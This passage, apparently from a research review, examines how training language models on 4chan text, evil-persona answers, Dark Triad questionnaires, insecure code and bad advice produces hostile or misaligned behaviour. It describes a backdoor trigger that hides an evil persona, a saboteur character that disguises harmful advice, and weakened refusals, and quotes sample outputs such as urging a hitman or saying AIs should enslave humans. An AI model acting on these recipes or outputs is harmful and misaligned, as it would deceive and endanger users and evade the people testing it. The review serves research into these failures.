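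Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva and colleagues found that only 37 per cent of the archive's posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. By that measure, when 4chan made up 10 per cent of a model's training data, slightly less than 4 per cent of the data was toxic. The rest of the 4chan text was ordinary argument and chatter, which may also have affected the results.

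The effect on general ability was small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens scored as follows:

| 4chan share (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | Difference from the clean model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.2 | |
| 5 | 31.5 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 32.1 | +0.9 |
| 15 | 32.4 | +1.2 |
| 20 | 32.8 | +1.6 |
| 25 | 31.4 | +0.2 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so none of these models scored well. The steady rise in scores as the share of 4chan text increased to 20 per cent is suggestive, but two training runs per mixture are too few to rule out luck. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51 or 52 per cent for every mixture. On one of them, BoolQ, accuracy was 58 per cent without 4chan text, 50 per cent with a 10 per cent share and 57 per cent with a 20 per cent share, which shows how much such scores can vary for no obvious reason.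 Together, the results suggest that a moderate amount of 4chan text did no clear harm to general ability and may have helped a little.

Li and colleagues asked the models whether passages from a dataset called ToxiGen were toxic, and accuracy rose with the share of 4chan text in the training data. They also trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between words. Each probe was a simple classifier that labelled passages as toxic or harmless using only that head's activations. Average probe accuracy was higher with 25 per cent 4chan text than with none, but only by about 0.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which mattered more for their purpose because steering used only the 30 best heads.

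### Toxicity before and after treatment

Without any treatment, the models wrote more toxic text as the 4chan share rose from 0 to 20 per cent. This is what anyone would expect from training on 4chan, and it is easy to miss behind a title about good models. The improvement appeared only after Li and colleagues took steps to reduce toxicity. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations, and scored the output with Perspective from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text, the best share for steering:

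| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
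| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The loss columns show how well each model still predicts ordinary web text; lower is better. Strong steering made the 4chan model the least toxic of all, but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means the probability it assigns to the correct next token fell by 46 per cent on average (as a geometric mean).

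It is therefore fairer to compare models with similar damage. The 4chan model with weak steering is less toxic than the clean model with medium steering on both sets of prompts, and its loss is lower too. The advantage is less consistent with heavier steering. The 4chan model with medium steering has nearly the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen passages, which may partly explain why steering worked so well on that set.

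After preference training, which people can also use in reverse to make a model hostile, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean one on both sets, at almost the same loss. This result is better evidence that the effect is general, because preference training does not depend on the probes. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage of about two points.

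Above a 10 per cent share, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues warn that the best share will probably differ for other models and datasets. They also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the clean one, but with so few prompts that gap could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on both.

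None of this vindicates Kilcher's claim, because he trained a finished model only on /pol/ and did nothing afterwards to make it polite. Li and colleagues mixed a limited amount of 4chan text into pretraining, where the model could learn it as one kind of writing among many. Their results do not explain Assistant_Pepe's scores either, since that model also got its 4chan data through fine-tuning. The results do give developers a reason to keep some hateful pages in pretraining data, if they plan to train the model further before anyone uses it.

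### Keeping the facts and removing the abuse

Another way to use 4chan text is to clean it first. For *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Google DeepMind took 100,000 random threads from the /pol/ archive and picked one message and one reply from each. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite every pair to remove the toxic content and keep the rest.

The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini had invented from scratch. The starting figure is surprisingly low, because 37 per cent of the archive's posts score above 0.5, so the average would be at least 0.185 even if every other post scored zero. Jiang and colleagues probably averaged over several of Perspective's categories, some of them rare, or used a newer version of the service. The drop is still informative because they scored both sets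 of text the same way.

To check whether the useful content had survived, they had Gemini turn facts from the original posts into questions and answers, and used 5,000 of these as a quiz. A small Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92 per cent correctly, more than it had before the training. The size of the increase matters more than the 92 per cent, since a model trained on much of the web could answer many such questions without this fine-tuning. The quiz also measures agreement with the answers Gemini drew from the posts, and those answers may not all be true.

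Rewriting can also lose information. In a separate test of the same method, Jiang and colleagues removed private details from descriptions of invented companies. A model trained on the original descriptions answered 32 per cent of questions about public facts correctly, compared with 25 per cent for one trained on the rewritten descriptions. Comparing a model trained on raw /pol/ posts with one trained on the cleaned posts would show how much the cleaning reduced performance.

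The fine-tuned model also sounded more like a person. When Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to identify text written by a language model, it missed 31 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 4.2 per cent before the training. Human readers might have done better or worse than Gemini, but the result suggests that much of what makes forum posts seem human can survive when most of the abuse is removed. The rewritten posts were also nearly as varied as the originals. Pairs of Gemini's invented conversations shared about three times as much of their wording as pairs of rewritten posts did. This variety may be the best practical reason for a developer to use 4chan data.

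## Experiments that train a hostile character directly

A model trained on forum posts imitates many different people. Researchers who want to study one hostile character therefore usually have another language model write the training answers, so that they are all in the same character's voice. They can also train a second model on similar questions with different answers and compare the two models.

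### Advice from an evil assistant

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, to give malicious advice. They took ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance and had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer them as an assistant that wants people to suffer. They trained each fine-tuned model on the 6,000 answers for a single topic. In one example, a user asks why an ankle hurts after cold showers. The answer correctly suggests poor circulation, inflammation or nerve trouble, then describes the prospect of chronic pain with relish and tells the user to let it get worse.

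For comparison, Su and colleagues trained the same models on incorrect advice with no malice in it. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored the answers of both. One score covered only an intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so rudeness and mistakes did not count. Another measured how strongly an answer expressed the evil character. A judge that has to write a number gives some probability to every possible number, and this score is the weighted average

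score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

where s runs from 0 to 100 and p(s) is the probability the judge gives it. The average is less noisy than whichever single number the judge happens to write.

The models trained on evil answers scored much higher on both measures, while those trained on incorrect advice stayed near zero. The malice also spread to other topics, which is more informative because 6,000 malicious answers were likely to have some effect. A model trained only on health questions also gave harmful advice about careers and cars. But the evil character carried over to other topics less strongly than two others that Su and colleagues trained in the same way, a flatterer and a confident fabricator.

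Su and colleagues conclude that training on a character causes stronger and more transferable harm than training on errors. This conclusion depends partly on which errors they chose. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained the same Llama model on subtly harmful advice, and 23 to 27 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. The judge may also have detected harm more readily in the evil models. Its instructions describe evil as malice, cruelty and satisfaction in human pain, which is very close to what GPT-5 was told to write, so it could miss less overt harm.

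Scores on the MMLU exam hardly changed after training on evil answers but fell after training on incorrect advice. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that training on evil answers changed the models' disposition without reducing their ability. That seems right, but a simple difference in the training data could explain why only one group's scores fell. The evil answer about the ankle is medically sound except for its recommendations, whereas incorrect advice trains the model to make false statements.

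### Malice with a switch

Su and colleagues also trained models to be evil only when a prompt began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or a rare word. Half of the 1,000 training examples had the trigger and a malicious answer. The other half had the same questions without the trigger, and helpful answers. After training, the models expressed the evil character strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it.

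Five hundred hostile examples were therefore enough to train in the character, and adding 500 harmless ones hid it. Anyone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger, including someone who had downloaded it from Hugging Face, would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The researchers then gave the models 100 harmful requests, each framed to suit the character. For example, they told the evil model that it was intellectually superior and had no ethical constraints. The original Llama model gave usable harmful instructions 1 per cent of the time and the original Qwen model never did. Training on evil answers raised these rates to 76 per cent for Llama and 81 per cent for Qwen. The models with a switch gave such instructions 89 and 95 per cent of the time with the trigger, but refused 95 and 97 per cent of harmful requests without it.

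These figures do not measure malice, because the fabricating version of Qwen also complied 81 per cent of the time when given prompts suited to its own character, and the flattering version 45 per cent. Training on any of these characters seems to weaken refusals, at least for prompts that suit the character. The judge also checked only whether an answer contained harmful instructions, not whether they would work, and a model trained to make things up may well give instructions that don't.

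### Thirty-six questionnaire answers

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on a much smaller amount of data, taken from personality tests. They trained the models to have narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), which psychologists group together as the Dark Triad. Before the fine-tuning, they tested 318 people on these traits and on empathy, and 277 of them also completed a set of games and moral choices.

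Each training example asked how the model would respond to a statement from a questionnaire, such as "It is wise to flatter important people". The answer was that it strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever indicated more of the trait. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64. A combined set had about 140. Twenty of the psychopathic statements broke OpenAI's usage rules and had to be left out when training its models.

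The 36 answers differ only in the choice between "agree" and "disagree", so together they contain no more information than 36 coin tosses. That is far too little to teach a model what a manipulative person is like. The models must have learned this in their earlier training, and the fine-tuning got them to answer as such a person would.

Lulla and colleagues used seven starting models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of Google's Gemini Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama is open-weight. The results below are averages over the starting models, so they do not show how much Llama changed.

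| Measure | Original | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy, 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Accepts harm without good reason (%) | 22.3 | 54.0 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 44.3 |
| Accepts harm for a greater good (%) | 49.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
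| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
| Honesty that helps someone else, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | 2.31 |

The trait scores come from the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire. All the trained models scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic, so the training seems to have produced a generally antisocial character more than any particular trait. The combined models were trained on about 140 examples but were on the whole no more extreme than the Machiavellian models, which were trained on 36.

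Lulla and colleagues argue that the models closely mirrored antisocial people. For example, narcissistic models told the most selfish lies, and such lies were also among the predictors of narcissism in their human sample. But their statistical model of human narcissism had a cross-validated R² of −0.09, so it predicted new people's scores slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. The R² was 0.26 for Machiavellianism and 0.54 for psychopathy, so comparisons with people are more meaningful for those traits.

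### Did the models learn a disposition or a way of answering?

The training and part of the testing both used questionnaires, so the models may have learned little beyond how to fill in questionnaires. To reduce this risk, Lulla and colleagues made half of the training answers "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model could not get high scores just by learning to agree. They also trained models on the opposite answers, and these scored lower than the originals on all three traits.

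The Short Dark Triad shares no items with the training data, which Lulla and colleagues regard as critical evidence that the models had not memorised their answers. However, the content overlaps heavily. For example, the test has one statement about feeling embarrassed by compliments, and the narcissism training set has two. A high score shows that a model can apply its training to reworded statements, but it does not show that the model would treat anyone badly.

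The moral choices and the lying task are better evidence because they do not require the model to describe itself. The moral choices include ten dilemmas in which harming someone would serve a greater good and ten in which the harm is wrong on any ordinary view. In the lying task, the model can get a larger payoff by misleading another player.

However, the models also answered these tasks with a bare choice, and random answering could explain some of the shifts. A model that picked at random would accept harm half the time and tell 1.5 lies out of 3, which is roughly what the trained models did in the lying task and in the dilemmas without a good reason for harm. Lulla and colleagues report that the models had overfitted to short answers, which made them less usable and worse at following instructions, so some random answering is quite possible.

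Random answers cannot explain the other dilemmas, where acceptance of harm rose from 50 per cent to about 70. A habit of answering "yes" could. If a model turned a share f of its answers into "yes" whatever the question, a rate r would become

r + f(1 − r)

With f at 0.41, the original rates of 22.3 and 49.6 per cent would become 54 and 70 per cent, close to the Machiavellian models' scores of 54.0 and 71.2. The fit is less close for the other models. The balanced training answers make a habit of answering "yes" less likely, but they cannot rule it out, because "yes" meant accepting harm in all 20 dilemmas. Including some dilemmas in which "yes" was the harmless answer would have been an easy way to check for this habit.

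Lulla and colleagues also used a system prompt that told the model it simulated personality profiles and should reflect the traits it had learned, so the model may have been playing a part on request. The researchers stress that the training data contained no instruction to deceive or harm anyone, but the prompt did ask for behaviour that matched the traits.

The statistical tests overstate how firm the results are because they treat repeated runs of one model as separate observations. Still, the questionnaire scores changed a lot in both directions, and the models probably learned to answer as a certain kind of person. It is unknown whether they would also do so in an ordinary conversation. Su and colleagues tested this more directly by reading their evil models' replies to people who asked for advice.

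### A saboteur that sounds helpful

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters into three small open-weight chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the characters, such as the poetic and remorseful ones, are pleasant or merely odd. The "misaligned" character is a saboteur that hides its malice in advice that looks useful.

For each character, Maiya and colleagues first wrote a list of about ten first-person statements by hand. One of the saboteur's statements is that it gives plausible advice that may mislead people or cause them trouble. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the list and answered prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts normally. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers.

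In the last stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, in forms such as letters and diary entries, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on these texts too. The two training stages used about 14 million tokens per character on average, far more than in the questionnaire study.

To see what had changed, they gave each model pairs of trait words and told it to adopt one from each pair without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the model's next answer. Across 25,000 such choices, the saboteur version of Llama was more likely to act argumentative and less likely to act remorseful than before the training. Unlike the trait scores of Lulla and colleagues, this method doesn't rely on a model's description of itself.

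The saboteurs also did worse on benchmarks of knowledge. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, and the scores are percentages:

| Model | TruthfulQA, before and after | ARC Challenge, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9, 34.1 | 59.2, 41.9 | 67.4, 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7, 35.6 | 59.0, 52.7 | 74.1, 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9, 35.8 | 59.0, 49.3 | 60.6, 56.8 |

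Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may be by design, because the saboteur is supposed to give subtly wrong answers and its training data contained many of them. The Qwen results fit that explanation best. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by 19 points while its MMLU score barely changed, so the model is unlikely to have lost much knowledge. Llama's MMLU score fell by more than 13 points, which is harder to interpret because it could be sabotage, damage to the model or both.

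Su and colleagues' evil models kept their MMLU scores, so a hostile character does not have to make a model less accurate. An assistant can be openly cruel and still give correct answers, although one playing a saboteur has to give wrong ones.

### Subtlety and persistence

Maiya and colleagues say their method produces subtler and more convincing malice than other methods, which tend to produce something like a cartoon villain. They call this finding anecdotal and illustrate it with a single comparison, in which a user who has had enough of her husband asks what to do. A version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code generates a recommendation to hire a hitman. The reply from the saboteur version of Llama is that people sometimes stay married out of habit, followed by a question about whether there is any real reason to continue.

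The second reply is subtler and perhaps more dangerous, since a real user might listen to it. It also resembles something a careless but well-meaning friend might say, so one reply is not enough to identify malice. The two replies come from different starting models and different kinds of training data, and published examples of misbehaviour tend to be the most striking ones.

The instructions behind the training data could explain much of the difference. Su and colleagues had GPT-5 write answers with "overt malice", and their models became theatrical. Maiya and colleagues wrote a character that conceals its malice, and it does so in the example they give. To show that the method matters, someone would need to train an openly evil character with Maiya and colleagues' method, or a saboteur with ordinary fine-tuning, and have people rate the results without knowing which is which.

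There is better evidence that the characters last. Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 prompts, each with eight different instructions meant to break the character. Some told the model to stop playing a role, and one told it to answer like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier recognised the character from the answer more often with the trained models than with models given the character in a system prompt, which often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering did nearly as well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

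In another test, the original model answered a question normally, and the trained model continued when the user asked to hear more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the stage in which models wrote about themselves, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

All of these scores are averages over the 11 characters, and the saboteur may differ from the rest. A saboteur that sounds like a helpful assistant is harder to recognise than sarcasm or poetry, and is easily mistaken for a model that has actually stopped playing the character. Some of the instructions were weak tests, since a model whose default character is malicious can obey a request to be itself and stay malicious. The results suggest that fine-tuning makes a character the model's default behaviour, but they do not establish how well the malicious character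 survives a direct order to be harmless.

### Tests on forum posts and other human writing

All of these experiments used answers from language models or short questionnaire replies, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of training on forum posts. The closest thing to a controlled experiment on 4chan text is a group of models that David Africa made in February 2026. According to Featherless' *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s1098_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026), Africa fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a chat model, and warned users that the result was a research model trained "bad on purpose".

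The long name seems to record the training settings, and Featherless lists five more versions whose names differ only in the number after the "s". That number is probably a random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. Repeating the training with six seeds would show how much the effect depends on chance, which few studies of hostile models have checked. Africa also made matching models from data labelled "incel slang" and "unsafe DIY", presumably to compare several kinds of bad data.

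No published study of these models appears to exist, and their listings do not include the amount of 4chan text used or a description of how the models behave. There also seems to be no other published experiment that tests whether fine-tuning a chat model on forum posts makes it respond maliciously to ordinary requests.

The experiment closest to GPT-4chan, by Vetter and colleagues, trained on web pages instead of forum posts. The researchers used signals inside the models to select pages about villains, domination and similar themes from a set of one million. A language model then wrote a suitable question for each selected page and tidied the text without changing its content. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 500 or 1,000 of these question-and-text pairs and tested them with eight open-ended questions, collecting 30 answers to each.

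The highest rate of harmful answers was 4.6 per cent, from Gemma 3 27B, which also gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, Gemma gave harmful answers 10.4 per cent of the time and incoherent ones less than 10 per cent. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap because an incoherent answer could not count as harmful. Among coherent answers only, the rates of harmful answers are about 7 and 12 per cent.

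The theme of the pages also mattered, as answers that GPT-4o-mini based on random pages led to a rate of only 4.0 per cent in Gemma 3. But the theme was apparently not enough without the right form. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the direct-answer format or something about the way language models write made the difference. Hostile replies by real people to real questions would help to separate these explanations.

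This result is a reason to doubt that a chat model would turn malicious after training on a few thousand forum posts. It is not conclusive, because many of the pages were blog posts or descriptions of fictional villains, whereas /pol/ posters often express their own hostility. The result also has little bearing on GPT-4chan, which started from a base model.

### Differences between starting models

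Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may react differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets, using the same settings throughout. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including abuse, deception and hostility to humanity, and expressed each change as

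Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves.

The average was 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the questionnaire study. It was only 0.08 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, the two newest models, though Gemma 4's value for deception alone was 0.43. Model size had no clear effect.

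Better safety training may have protected the newer models, but Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8. It has an unusual design, and their LoRA add-on left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Training all of its parameters might give a very different result. Most of the 13 datasets also taught something narrower than a hostile character, so training on thousands of openly evil answers might still make both models hostile.

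### Models, doses and effects

| Study | Models | Dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B | 6,000 evil answers on one topic | Malicious advice on other topics too; MMLU almost unchanged |
| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B | 500 evil answers with a trigger, 500 harmless ones without | Evil with the trigger, close to normal without it |
| Lulla and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B and six closed models | 36 questionnaire answers | Machiavellianism up from 2.73 to 4.22 out of 5; more acceptance of harm |
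| Maiya and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B | About 14 million tokens | Subtly bad advice in a published example; TruthfulQA down 8 to 19 points |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | 500 or 1,000 human-written web pages | At most 4.6% harmful answers, with much incoherence |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | 1,000 model-written answers inspired by such pages | Up to 10.8% harmful answers, mostly coherent |
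| David Africa's models, listed by Featherless | Qwen2.5 7B | 4chan text, amount not stated | No results found |

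## Experiments in which hostility spreads from narrower training data

The evil assistants, the questionnaire-trained models and the saboteurs all learned from data that expressed a hostile character or trait. A model can also become hostile after training on answers that contain no hostile remarks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

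### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In an experiment first made public in February 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, such as a program that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer alter it. The users in these examples had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention one.

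After the training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user said they were bored, one reply suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues asked eight such questions many times and used a language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. About 20 per cent of the answers were coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

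GPT-4o did not change in this way after training on secure answers to the same requests, so programming alone was not the cause. It also did not change when the user in each example had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for a class. The code was the same as in the dataset that did cause the change, but providing it on request is helpful rather than a betrayal of the user's trust. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters more than their content.

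The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to stop refusing harmful requests. That model complied with such requests but did not become broadly malicious, whereas the model trained on insecure code usually still refused them. This is much better evidence that compliance and malice are separate traits than the hobbyists' informal ratings are.

The training data does not have to contain sentences. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, then trained new copies of the model on the numbers without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting models gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same format as the training data, so a test that used only ordinary questions would have missed much of the effect.

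Narrow training can apparently make a model broadly misaligned even if the model was never trained as an assistant. This is relevant to GPT-4chan, which started from a base model. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, and it then answered every question with code. When they placed the questions inside a small web program, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version did. The exact rates are unreliable because some answers, such as a snippet that pops up an invitation to join a cult, were both insecure code and hostile.

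### Bad advice and the dose

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. It then wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and more so than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. The correct answers had no such effect. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

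Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment by mixing correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong. Insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the data (4,500 examples). These were the lowest shares they tested that had a visible effect, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

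The gap between the health and code models may also be smaller than it looks. Health questions made up 23 per cent of the test, so some of the health model's harmful answers may have been the behaviour it was trained on. The code models sometimes answered with code, which did not count as misaligned. Because the total number of training examples was fixed, the researchers replaced every bad answer they removed with a good one. The results therefore show how much good data it takes to suppress the effect, but not how few bad examples could cause it on their own.

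In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, only on insecure code and tested it repeatedly during training. After about 1,000 examples, it had learned at least 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code, but it was not yet significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. The difference appeared soon afterwards. This suggests that developers could avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic because, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, misalignment began to rise while the model was still getting better at the coding task.

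Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. Turner and colleagues also tested models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, though misalignment was generally rarer in smaller models. They could produce misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA add-on to a single matrix, an add-on that contains only 8,192 numbers if the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096.

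A change this small must draw on something the model had already learned, as with the 36 questionnaire answers. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers without showing it any examples of bad advice, and it also became misaligned. They attribute much of the effect to a "toxic persona" that the model had learned before any fine-tuning.

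A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, without becoming generally malicious. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that training finds this narrow solution only with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model. General misalignment achieves a lower loss and better survives small disturbances to the model, so giving bad advice on every subject is a simpler way to fit the data than giving bad advice on just one.

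The kind of character a model takes on depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Obviously wrong advice produced more absurd or satirical answers than subtly wrong advice did. None of this behavior is much like a 4chan user's, and most of the data came from language models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written text, they found broad misalignment only if the model also became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. This fits the weak results that Vetter and colleagues got from web pages.

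### Swearing without malice

The experiment closest to a foul-mouthed forum model changed only the wording of harmless answers. For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, megasilverfist had Llama 3.1 8B describe topics taken at random from Wikipedia's article titles. Another model rewrote the descriptions with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then rejected any rewrites that insulted the reader, demeaned a group or added speculation, which left about 2,000. megasilverfist fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the polite originals, then asked both the eight questions from the insecure-code study.

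The swearing copy changed drastically, but mostly by becoming coarse and opinionated. It said that as ruler of the world it would introduce a global minimum wage and ban most fossil fuels. When offered a wish, it once asked for the FBI's file on the rock band The Doors. It also sometimes insulted the user, although its training data were not supposed to contain such insults, so a little hostility spread from the swearing. Some of its answers made less sense than before.

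The model judge rated many of these answers as badly misaligned. With the original judge's instructions, it gave 10 out of 100 to an enthusiastic, profane description of the Svalbard seed vault. megasilverfist then switched to another judge and told it that swearing was acceptable. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the new judge still gave 0 to the wish for the FBI file.

megasilverfist then read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and considered only 10 of them clearly malicious and another 2 merely selfish. The other 63 were neither. One of the malicious answers asked for help in tracking down a woman who had left. Even the harmful answers sounded more like an unpleasant person than a cartoon villain. The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious answers at all, so the swearing probably did cause some real harm.

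These counts are one person's judgement, with family members checking ten of them. megasilverfist does not give the total number of answers, so the counts cannot be turned into a rate of malice. Only 13 per cent of the judge's worst ratings went to answers counted as clearly malicious, so those ratings were a poor guide to malice in this model. megasilverfist later reported in *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions* that profanity and other kinds of data also change models' internals in different ways.

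Swearing may have a special link to bad behaviour, because megasilverfist found that ordinary chat models also give some misaligned answers when prompted to swear. Changing typography seems to do less. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary assistant answers rewritten in capitals, in lower case or without punctuation. None of these versions caused significantly more misalignment than the unaltered answers, but those were a poor baseline because some were already questionable.

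### A scatological model and its controls

For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Jonathan Bostock had Claude write 200 correct, harmless answers that all involved excrement but did not use crude language. One, for example, recommends manure for improving a farmer's crops. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers in an afternoon and asked it each of the eight questions 200 times. Most of its answers were harmless, but a few were harmful and had nothing to do with excrement. One expressed a wish to hack into government systems, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

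Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can make 1 or 2 per cent of a model's answers misaligned. Bostock then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the scatological model.

The control was not a perfect match. The scatological answers began with a loss of about 6 per token (a probability of roughly 1 in 400 for the correct token), compared with 3 (roughly 1 in 20) for the ordinary ones. Both fell to about 1, so the scatological data had to change the model more. But a high initial loss alone does not seem to explain the result. Another reader rewrote the answers in the style of spiritual teaching, which raised the initial loss to about 7, and saw less misalignment than Bostock had.

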